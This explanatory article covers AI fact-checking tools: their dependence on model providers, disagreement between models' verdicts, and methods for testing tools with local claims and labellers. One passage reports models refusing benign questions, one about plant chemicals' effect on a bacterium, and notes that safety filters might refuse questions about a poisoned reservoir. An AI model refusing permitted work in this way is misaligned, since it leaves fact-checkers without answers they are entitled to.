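A fact-checking tool may contain several models, and they do not all carry the same risk. Some run on a company's servers, and the company can change, restrict or withdraw them. Others are *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them.

Full Fact uses both kinds. Its claim classifier, which sorts sentences by the type of claim they make, uses BERT, a model that Google built and released openly, according to Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*. Full Fact trained it further on sentences its own people had labelled. Its newer prototype, Raphael, uses Google's Gemini to find harmful health claims in videos, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI*.

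| Tool | Model inside | Who could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's claim classifier | BERT, with further training by Full Fact | Nobody, if Full Fact keeps its copy |
| Full Fact's Raphael prototype | Google's Gemini | Google |
| X's Community Writer | Grok | SpaceXAI |
| Meedan's tipline matching | A model Meedan developed | Meedan |

Google could not take back BERT when it ended its funding, but it could withdraw Gemini, although nothing suggests that it plans to. Full Fact has also added larger generative models over the past two years, according to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter. These models estimate how harmful a claim might be and catch rewordings that the older system would miss. Without them, Full Fact could still find claims but would miss more repeats.

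A fact-checking tool won't necessarily work in every language its underlying model covers. Google trained BERT on text in more than 100 languages, while Full Fact's tools work in three. Most of the difference comes from the cost of having local fact-checkers label sentences and review the results in each new language. Losing a funder can therefore stop a tool from reaching a new language, even when the model is free.

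### Nineteen days without two models

Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

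A newsroom in Nairobi or Manila could not have influenced the decision. If its tool ran on one of the two models, it could have switched to an older Anthropic model, which would have been somewhat less accurate, particularly in languages where weaker models do badly. It could also have switched to another American company, which would still answer to the same government, or run an open-weight model on its own computers if someone on the staff knew how to set one up. Otherwise, its staff would have had to check claims by hand until July. At the earlier estimate of six checks a week for a team of three, they would have finished about 16 in those 19 days.

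Some newsrooms might not notice if their fact-checking tool switched AI models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking company Lenz and academic partners, compared five models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, returned no usable answer for 145 of 1,000 claims. The researchers' software sent these claims to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the answers under Fable 5's name. The researchers disclosed this, but a commercial tool could do the same without telling its users. A newsroom should ask its supplier which model produced each answer and how it will announce changes.

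Two claims failed because both models refused to answer. One was about hacking a games console and the other about the effect of plant chemicals on a bacterium, which the researchers saw no obvious reason to refuse. A provider's safety filters might also refuse questions about poison in a reservoir, so it makes sense to try such questions before adopting a tool.

Terms of service can limit a tool in less visible ways. The Lenz researchers wanted all five models to exclude Lenz's own website from their searches, but they could not set this for Gemini with a standard developer key because Google offers the option only in an enterprise version. A newsroom that wants a tool to exclude a site known for hoaxes could have the same problem.

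### Would another model give the same verdict?

The Lenz comparison also shows how much switching models could change a newsroom's results. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research to judge claims people had submitted to Lenz since May 2026. Each model could search the web and had to choose one of five verdicts from "true" to "false". All five gave a usable verdict on 997 claims.

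| Widest gap between any two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None, all five agreed | 37% |
| One category, such as "true" and "mostly true" | 40% |
| Two categories | 12% |
| Three categories | 8% |
| "True" against "false" | 3% |

Lenz's headline finding is that the models disagreed on 63 per cent of claims. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, so it benefits if people doubt a single chatbot's answer. In most of the disagreements the models were only one category apart, and fact-checkers often differ by that much too. The more useful figure is the 23 per cent of claims on which two models were at least two categories apart. The researchers asked each model only once, so some of the disagreement may come from variation in a single model's answers to the same question.

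Any two of the models gave the same label on 49 to 76 per cent of claims. A newsroom that replaced one with another might therefore get different labels for a quarter to a half of its claims, even if both models were equally accurate overall.

The models' stated confidence would change as well. Suppose a tool sends a claim to a human checker whenever the model rates its confidence below 9 out of 10. It would send about half of the claims with Fable 5 and about 4 per cent with Gemini. After a switch from Fable 5 to Gemini, the checkers would see far fewer claims, and the tool would not show them why.

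The study has no human verdicts to compare with the models' answers, so it cannot show which model was right. It can still help with shared errors. If many newsrooms use the same model, they may all publish the same mistake, and a second newsroom's agreement would add little evidence. Comparing two models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

For claims with a true or false answer, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each model is wrong on a share e of claims and they disagree on a share d, the share on which both are wrong is

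s = e − d/2

The table uses this formula for two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of claims.

| They disagree on | Both are wrong on | Chance of an error when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of claims | 4% | 6% |
| 20% of claims | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4% of claims | 18% | 19% |

The models' agreement is reassuring in the first row, where their errors are independent, but a second model is almost useless in the last row, where the two make nearly all the same mistakes. Frequent disagreement is therefore a good sign for a newsroom that can afford to consult two models, because it shows that many errors are not shared. The Lenz results suggest that this is the case, but calculating s requires the error rate, which requires human verdicts.

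Agreement among the models may also mean less for claims about poorly documented places. If all five models search the web and find the same mistaken article, they will probably all repeat it. The Lenz study gives results by subject, such as health and politics, but not by language or region, so it cannot show how often this happens.

Models from different countries may have different biases. Jacobson reports that Hibrid.info, a fact-checking organisation in Kosovo, gave identical questions to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate, though both made mistakes. Alice refused more often, especially on sensitive topics, and showed an ideological slant. The user's location could also change the answers. Newsrooms in countries where a foreign government is trying to influence opinion have a practical reason to consider where a model comes from.

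### AI answers and the sites they draw on

Chatbots depend on fact-checkers and local reporters too, because they often draw on published checks and news. The Lenz researchers tried to stop four of the five models from reading Lenz's website, and checked the sources that Gemini cited. Even so, the site appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 answers, including 10 where the page was Lenz's own verdict on the claim.

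The Reuters Institute's survey suggested that many readers do not follow these answers back to the sources. If visits fall, publishers have less to sell to advertisers and fewer chances to win subscribers or donors. Some will cut reporting, and the chatbots will have less to draw on.

There is evidence for parts of this loop. At the conference Jacobson covered, IFCN director Angie Holan said AI summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) reports that American local publishers' digital audiences are shrinking dramatically. But in the IFCN survey, 62 per cent of organisations reported a larger audience in 2025 and only 13.9 per cent a smaller one. Both findings can be true because fact-checkers are gaining viewers largely through short videos on social media, which people can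 watch without visiting the checker's site.

The loss of visits should hurt local newspapers more directly than fact-checkers, because newspapers sell advertising and subscriptions. Fact-checkers rely mainly on grants and platform contracts, but their funders may see fewer visits and conclude that the work no longer matters.

AI companies pay few of the fact-checkers whose work they may use. About four of the organisations surveyed (2.9 per cent) had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5 per cent in 2024. Most (62.8 per cent) let AI companies' software collect their pages, 14.6 per cent blocked it, and the rest were unsure.

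When a language has only one fact-checker, that organisation faces a difficult choice about whether to block AI companies from collecting its work. If it allows collection, it gets no payment and may get fewer visits. If it blocks them, people who ask a chatbot in that language may get an answer based on rumours or on reports written for another country. A small organisation has little bargaining power alone, but a regional network could negotiate for all its members, and 77.4 per cent of the surveyed organisations belong to one.

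### Cheaper models, local copies and spare providers

The cost of models is a weak objection because prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In November 2024, checking 1,000 claims with o1-preview cost $88.75. If prices keep falling at that rate, checking the same number of claims equally well would cost about 50 cents two years later. It may cost more in less common languages, because companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and models often split text in those languages into more tokens.

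The survey partly supports this reply. The share of organisations naming access to technology or tools as a major challenge fell from 44.3 to 30.7 per cent in a year, while 89.1 per cent still named funding. But a cheap model does not help during a withdrawal, and organisations still need money to pay the person who telephones the ministry.

Open-weight models protect better against withdrawal. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. In the matching tests described earlier, a model of that size confirmed matches well in Arabic, Hindi and Burmese when the instructions were in English, although shrinking it to fit a laptop may reduce its accuracy somewhat. Verdicts are harder, and on the health claims in AfrIFact, the open-weight Gemma-3-27B scored about 22 points below GPT-5.2 in the African languages. A newsroom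 could therefore keep a local copy as a reliable backup for matching, but should be more careful about using one for verdicts.

Running a local model also requires someone to install and maintain it. In the IFCN survey, 35 per cent of organisations named a lack of technical expertise as a barrier to using AI. A university or regional network could run one model for many newsrooms. The newsrooms would then depend on that institution, but it would be closer and easier to reach.

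A well-designed tool can switch providers quickly, and the Lenz researchers' software did so automatically. Checking the new model takes longer, because its verdicts, confidence scores and performance in the local language may all differ. A newsroom that has already tested a second model could probably switch in a day, but one that starts looking during an emergency would have to use an untested model or wait.

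The last reply is that small organisations already depended on others, so one more supplier changes little. On the evidence so far, losing money has done the most damage. Logically Facts closed and Full Fact lost a quarter of its staff, while the models withdrawn in June 2026 were back in less than three weeks. In the invented district, the desk might have spent an afternoon searching and translating if it lost a model, but if it lost its main grant, there might have been nobody to receive the nurse's message.

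That comparison holds only while people can still do the work without the tool. By the fourth week of the month-long study mentioned earlier, people who had been verifying news with an AI were less accurate on their own than at the start. An organisation that has replaced its only Amharic or Wolof speaker with a translation model has no speaker to fall back on, and hiring one may take longer than finding a new model.

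## Testing whether a tool helps an underserved community

A newsroom that wants a translation model to take over the work of its only Wolof speaker can first test the model on claims from the people the newsroom serves. A funder choosing between tools or a health official who wants a chatbot to answer rumours can do the same. They will have to run these tests themselves, because nobody seems to have published one that answers their question.

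### What existing studies of tools measure

No study, randomised or before-and-after, appears to have measured how an AI checking tool affects a community's coverage rate. Researchers have instead counted notes, surveyed users or tested readers' judgement.

The evidence on X's AI note writers comes closest to such a test. Miller and colleagues reported an 86 per cent rise in published notes between two four-week averages a year apart. They had no comparison group, so the rise includes the effect of anything else that changed at X, and they did not break it down by language. The AI notes seem to add to human notes rather than replace them. R Street found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI writers, which had produced only 93 notes in September 2025, reached 8,109 a month by the following February. But nobody counted the false posts that still had no note, so we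 can't calculate a coverage rate.

Researchers could use X's public data to compare the number of published notes in each language before and after AI writers arrived. A randomised test would give stronger evidence. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, randomly assigning posts to human and AI writers was not feasible because volunteers choose their own posts. That was an obstacle to comparing the quality of notes, but to measure coverage, X would only have to hide a random half of posts from AI writers and compare the share of each half that ends up with a note.

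R Street also estimates that AI notes may have saved $577,000 to $3.4 million of professional fact-checkers' labour. That is $100 to $600 for each of the about 5,700 published AI notes, and it is a saving only if somebody would otherwise have paid for the checks. Full Fact describes cases in which its tools helped, such as finding the vaccine claims in a two-hour podcast. Like its Arabic pilot, these accounts suggest that the tools save staff time, but they have no comparison group.

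### Deciding what "closing the gap" means

Evaluators have to choose the measure of success first, because the same result can look good or bad depending on the measure. Suppose a tool raises coverage in both a capital city and a hill district.

| | Capital | District | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40% | 5% | 8 | 35 points |
| With the tool | 60% | 15% | 4 | 45 points |

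The supplier could correctly report that the gap has halved, because doubtful claims were 8 times as likely to be answered in the capital as in the district before the tool (40 per cent against 5) and 4 times as likely afterwards (60 against 15). A critic could correctly reply that the gap has grown by 10 points, from 35 to 45. The ratio also grows if one counts unanswered claims instead. Doubtful claims were 1.6 times as likely to go unanswered in the district as in the capital before the tool (95 per cent against 60) and 2.1 times as likely afterwards (85 against 40).

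The ratio suits a developer who wants to know whether a service is growing faster where it was weakest. It is unreliable near zero, because a district that goes from one answered claim to two has doubled its coverage. The difference suits a government or platform that owes everyone the same service, since it shows how many more claims in every hundred go unanswered in the worse-served place. The district's own coverage suits an official responsible only for that district, where 85 claims in 100 still have no answer. A funder with a fixed budget needs the number of extra claims answered per dollar, but that measure alone will usually favour the capital, where a tool has more resources to draw on.

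A gap can also narrow because the better-served place gets worse. If the capital's fact-checking desk shut and coverage there fell from 40 to 20 per cent, while the district stayed at 5, the ratio would fall from 8 to 4 and the difference from 35 points to 15, but nobody would be better off. Any report of a narrower gap should therefore also give the level in each place.

### Collecting claims where people hear them

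Published fact-checks are the easiest source of test claims because they come with verdicts. Guo and colleagues' data include 236,954 of them. But fact-checks leave out claims that nobody checked. In the invented district, fact-checkers had checked six of the month's 40 doubtful claims. A tool could get a perfect score on a test built from those six and be useless on the other 34.

*AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of the images and other media used in misinformation, acknowledges that it can describe only claims that received a fact-check, but considers these a reasonable sample, at least somewhat in proportion to the harm the claims do. That is plausible where many organisations are looking for claims. In a language with one fact-checker or none, harmful claims may have gone unnoticed.

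For AfrIFact, Azime and colleagues had native speakers write claims from documents, with equal numbers that the document supported, refuted or left unsettled. This works well for comparing languages, but because every claim starts from a document, it cannot measure how often a community's real claims have no document to check them against.

Messages sent to tiplines are closer to what circulates. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* found that most of the popular content sent to an Indian tipline reached it before appearing in large public WhatsApp groups. But of the 580 text messages that Shahi and Hale analysed, 384 got no verdict, mostly because they were out of scope or lacked information. At that rate, a tester would need to sort about 590 text messages to get 200 with a definite verdict.

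The messages without a verdict should stay in the test as a separate group, since a good tool would decline to judge them or ask for more detail. One person wrote only, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious". True claims should also stay in, to catch a tool that labels every claim false. Of the 47 Telugu messages with a definite verdict, 19 were true.

Shahi and Hale studied only text, which made up 37.6 per cent of what people sent. A test that did the same would leave out recordings like the reservoir message. One way to collect recordings is to accept claims as WhatsApp voice messages, as the West African fact-checking project Dubawa does, so that people can take part without writing. Dubawa's volunteers signed people up at markets and places of worship in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

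Radio is harder because broadcasts are fleeting and stations are numerous, as Akinremi notes in describing a monitoring tool for Nigerian and Ghanaian stations. Software can help with the volume. During Ghana's 2024 election, Full Fact's tools monitored ten local stations, and in two weeks they found one false claim about free schooling repeated 12 times across radio, YouTube and Twitter. But the Ghanaian coalition using the tools worked in 45 languages, and the tools covered only three worldwide. A similar project monitors ten stations in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in Swahili and French, and ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* acknowledges that the project's Swahili transcription needs to improve.

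Evaluators should never use a tool to choose the claims it will be tested on. If its transcription software selects them from radio broadcasts, the test will leave out any broadcast the software cannot transcribe, and the tool can score well even where it misses the most claims. It is safer to record a random ten hours of radio a week and pay a local speaker to write down every doubtful claim.

### Having local speakers label the claims

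A Japanese benchmark published in October 2026 is a useful model for the next step. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected two AI answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Software split the answers into 1,913 single claims. Three native speakers then judged each claim separately as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using up to ten web pages that software had found.

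They also recorded the page, the passage and the date. The date matters because the answers to 46 per cent of the questions could change over time. The passage lets someone else check the label. Two more people labelled 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, and their labels and the original agreed on 94 per cent of them. This shows that the passages support the labels, but not that another person would have found the same passages.

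Niwa and colleagues also marked which claims directly answered the question and which were side details. The four most accurate of their six models were within half a percentage point of one another overall. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6 per cent, but it was right on 67.0 per cent of the direct answers, while the other three were right on 69.7 to 71.0 per cent. A local test could likewise mark claims that might get someone hurt and score them separately.

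Two of the benchmark's rules would not work in a poorly documented place. The first required evidence to come from a list of 1,397 websites, mostly those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. Annotators could not settle 29 per cent of the claims, even though all but two had at least one candidate page from the list. In the invented district, the list would exclude the pump log and the hospital's staff. Labellers there should accept a photographed record or a named official's account, and note who supplied it and when.

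Under the second rule, the annotators marked a claim that something has not happened as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. That is reasonable for a claim that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement, since the agency publishes its announcements. In the district, annotators following this rule would mark the claim that nobody poisoned the reservoir as supported because no website says that anyone did.

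The Japanese labelling cost about $7.50 and took about nine minutes of work per claim, so 200 claims would cost about $1,500 and take about 30 hours. Local claims would need at least this much, because these figures cover reading pages but not telephoning a ministry or visiting a pump. When money is short, labelling fewer claims well and allowing the label "could not settle" is better than letting labellers guess.

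Labellers should finish their work before anyone runs the tool. Asking them to mark the tool's answers as right or wrong is quicker, but a fluent answer can persuade someone who has not yet looked for evidence. At least two people should label each claim, because disagreements can reveal ambiguous messages, such as the one that could mean "poisoned" or "spoiled". In AfrIFact, agreement among labellers averaged between 0.74 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A much lower score would suggest that the claims or the instructions are unclear.

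### Running the tool in more than one way

Testers should give the tool each claim in the form residents would send it, such as a voice message. Transcription is often a weak point. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the makers of one African fact-checking tool had to keep refining how it handled African accents. A Nigerian newsroom, ICIR, built its own transcription and translation tool for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. According to JournalismAI's *ICIR*, one existing transcription product needed technical tuning before use and another was complex and costly.

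Running the same claims in several forms shows where a tool fails. For a voice message, there are four useful versions:

1. the original recording;
2. a transcript typed by a local speaker;
3. a machine translation of the transcript into English;
4. an English translation by a person.

If the tool does badly only on the recording, the problem is speech recognition, and a volunteer could solve it by typing out messages. If it does well only on the person's translation, the problem is language. If it fails on all four versions, it probably lacks evidence about the place, and better translation won't help.

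Tests should also include the kind of text that would normally surround a claim. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full AI answer to the prompt, the share of claims that one open model labelled as supported rose from 54 to 93 per cent, although it was instructed to judge the claim alone. Forwarded messages often contain similar text that makes a claim look more credible.

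A supplier's demonstration shows little if the right document is already loaded. When the six models were given the passage that settled the claim, their macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.08 of one another. When they had to pick the right source from up to ten pages, the gap between the best and worst scores grew to 0.25.

The results should show, for each language, how many claims the tool judged correctly, judged incorrectly and declined to judge. A single average can hide poor performance in one language. For example, if the tool correctly judges 90 per cent of 800 English claims but only 50 per cent of 200 claims in the local language, its overall accuracy is 82 per cent.

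A few residents should also try the tool, because people do not always respond as designers expect. Jaidka and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which their chatbot asked an American participant to describe a photograph. The participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic", and the chatbot went on to its next question.

### How many claims a test needs

Suppose a tool is right on 86 per cent of English claims and 78 per cent of claims in the local language, a difference of 8 points. With n different claims in each language, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is

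±1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies.

| Claims per language | Margin | Plausible size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 points | −2.6 to 18.6 points |
| 200 | 7.5 points | 0.5 to 15.5 points |
| 700 | 4.0 points | 4 to 12 points |

A test with 100 claims per language cannot show whether there is a gap. A test with 200 can just barely show that there is one, but the gap could still be negligible or very large. If the true gap is 8 points, only a little over half of tests with 200 claims per language would detect it. About 360 claims per language would raise that to 80 per cent.

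A tester needs fewer claims when using the same ones in both languages. Suppose a tester has 200 claims in both versions, and the tool is right in both on 150, in English only on 22, in the local language only on 6, and in neither on 22. The accuracies are again 86 and 78 per cent, but the margin of error falls to 5.1 points, because the 172 claims with the same result in both languages add no noise to the comparison. With these rates, 100 claims would be enough to detect the gap. The method requires a person to translate the claims carefully, and it measures only the effect of language. Testing the tool's knowledge of the place requires a separate set of local claims.

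Copies of the same rumour do not count as separate claims. If 200 messages are 40 rumours in five wordings each, and the tool treats all five wordings alike, the test has 40 claims per language and a margin of error of nearly 17 points. Niwa and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping all the claims from answers to the same question into one unit when they estimated the effect of chance.

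### Comparing the tool with a local checker

Almost any tool looks worthwhile when compared with having no tool. It is fairer to compare it with what else the money could buy, which in many places is a human fact-checker. The table uses the invented district's 40 claims a month and the earlier estimate of what a search and matching tool might achieve there. It assumes that a fact-checker finishes two checks a week, translates existing checks, and publishes only what she can support.

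| | Existing checks residents can use | New sound answers | Coverage rate | Wrong or unsupported verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Tool alone | 6 | 4 | 25% | about 8 |
| Half-time checker | 6 | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| Full-time checker | 6 | 8 | 35% | 0 |

On these assumptions, the tool matches a half-time checker on coverage but also gives residents about eight bad verdicts a month. The result depends heavily on how many claims online records can settle. If they could settle 20 of the district's unchecked claims instead of 10, the tool would give eight sound answers and match the full-time checker.

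The cost of the tool should include the subscription, hosting, fees to the AI company and the time of whoever runs it. Unlike a human fact-checker, a tool can serve ten districts for much less than ten times the cost of serving one. A regional funder might therefore reasonably choose the tool even if a single district would do better to hire someone. Both options need a way to get answers to people. In the Central African Republic, where few people are online, Centrafrique Check broadcasts its work on the radio in Sango, according to the Press Council of South Africa.

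If the test goes well, a trial can show whether the tool helps in practice. Staff toss a coin for each new rumour, using the tool on heads and working as before on tails. They then compare the share of rumours in each group that residents can find an answer to. Detecting a rise in that share from 10 to 25 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 100 rumours in each group, or five months of the district's claims. Claims that could endanger someone should stay out of the trial and go straight to a person.

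The comparison group needs some help too, even if only advice on how to search. *Althea* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted checking, included a group that received instructions but had to find and weigh the evidence without AI. Without such a group, researchers could mistake an improvement that came from the instructions for an effect of the tool.

### Rehearsing the loss of the provider

Before signing a contract, the organisation should switch the tool off for a week while claims keep arriving. Staff record how many checks they finish, and whether they can still open their archive and the list of people waiting for answers. They also run the labelled claims through a second model, preferably from another provider, and compare the two models' results in each language.

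The organisation should rehearse losing its largest funder as well as the AI model, because funding cuts are more common than lost models and have done more damage to fact-checkers. It should write a budget without that funder and decide which languages it would keep. If the same grant pays for both the tool and the only local speaker, losing the grant would remove the tool and its human backup.

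The coin-toss trial also prepares staff for losing the tool, because they keep checking half of the rumours without it. After the trial ends, some organisations may want to keep checking a smaller share this way, perhaps one rumour in ten. They can reuse the labelled claims to retest the tool whenever the supplier changes the model, as long as they keep the labels off the public web, where a tool that searches could find them.
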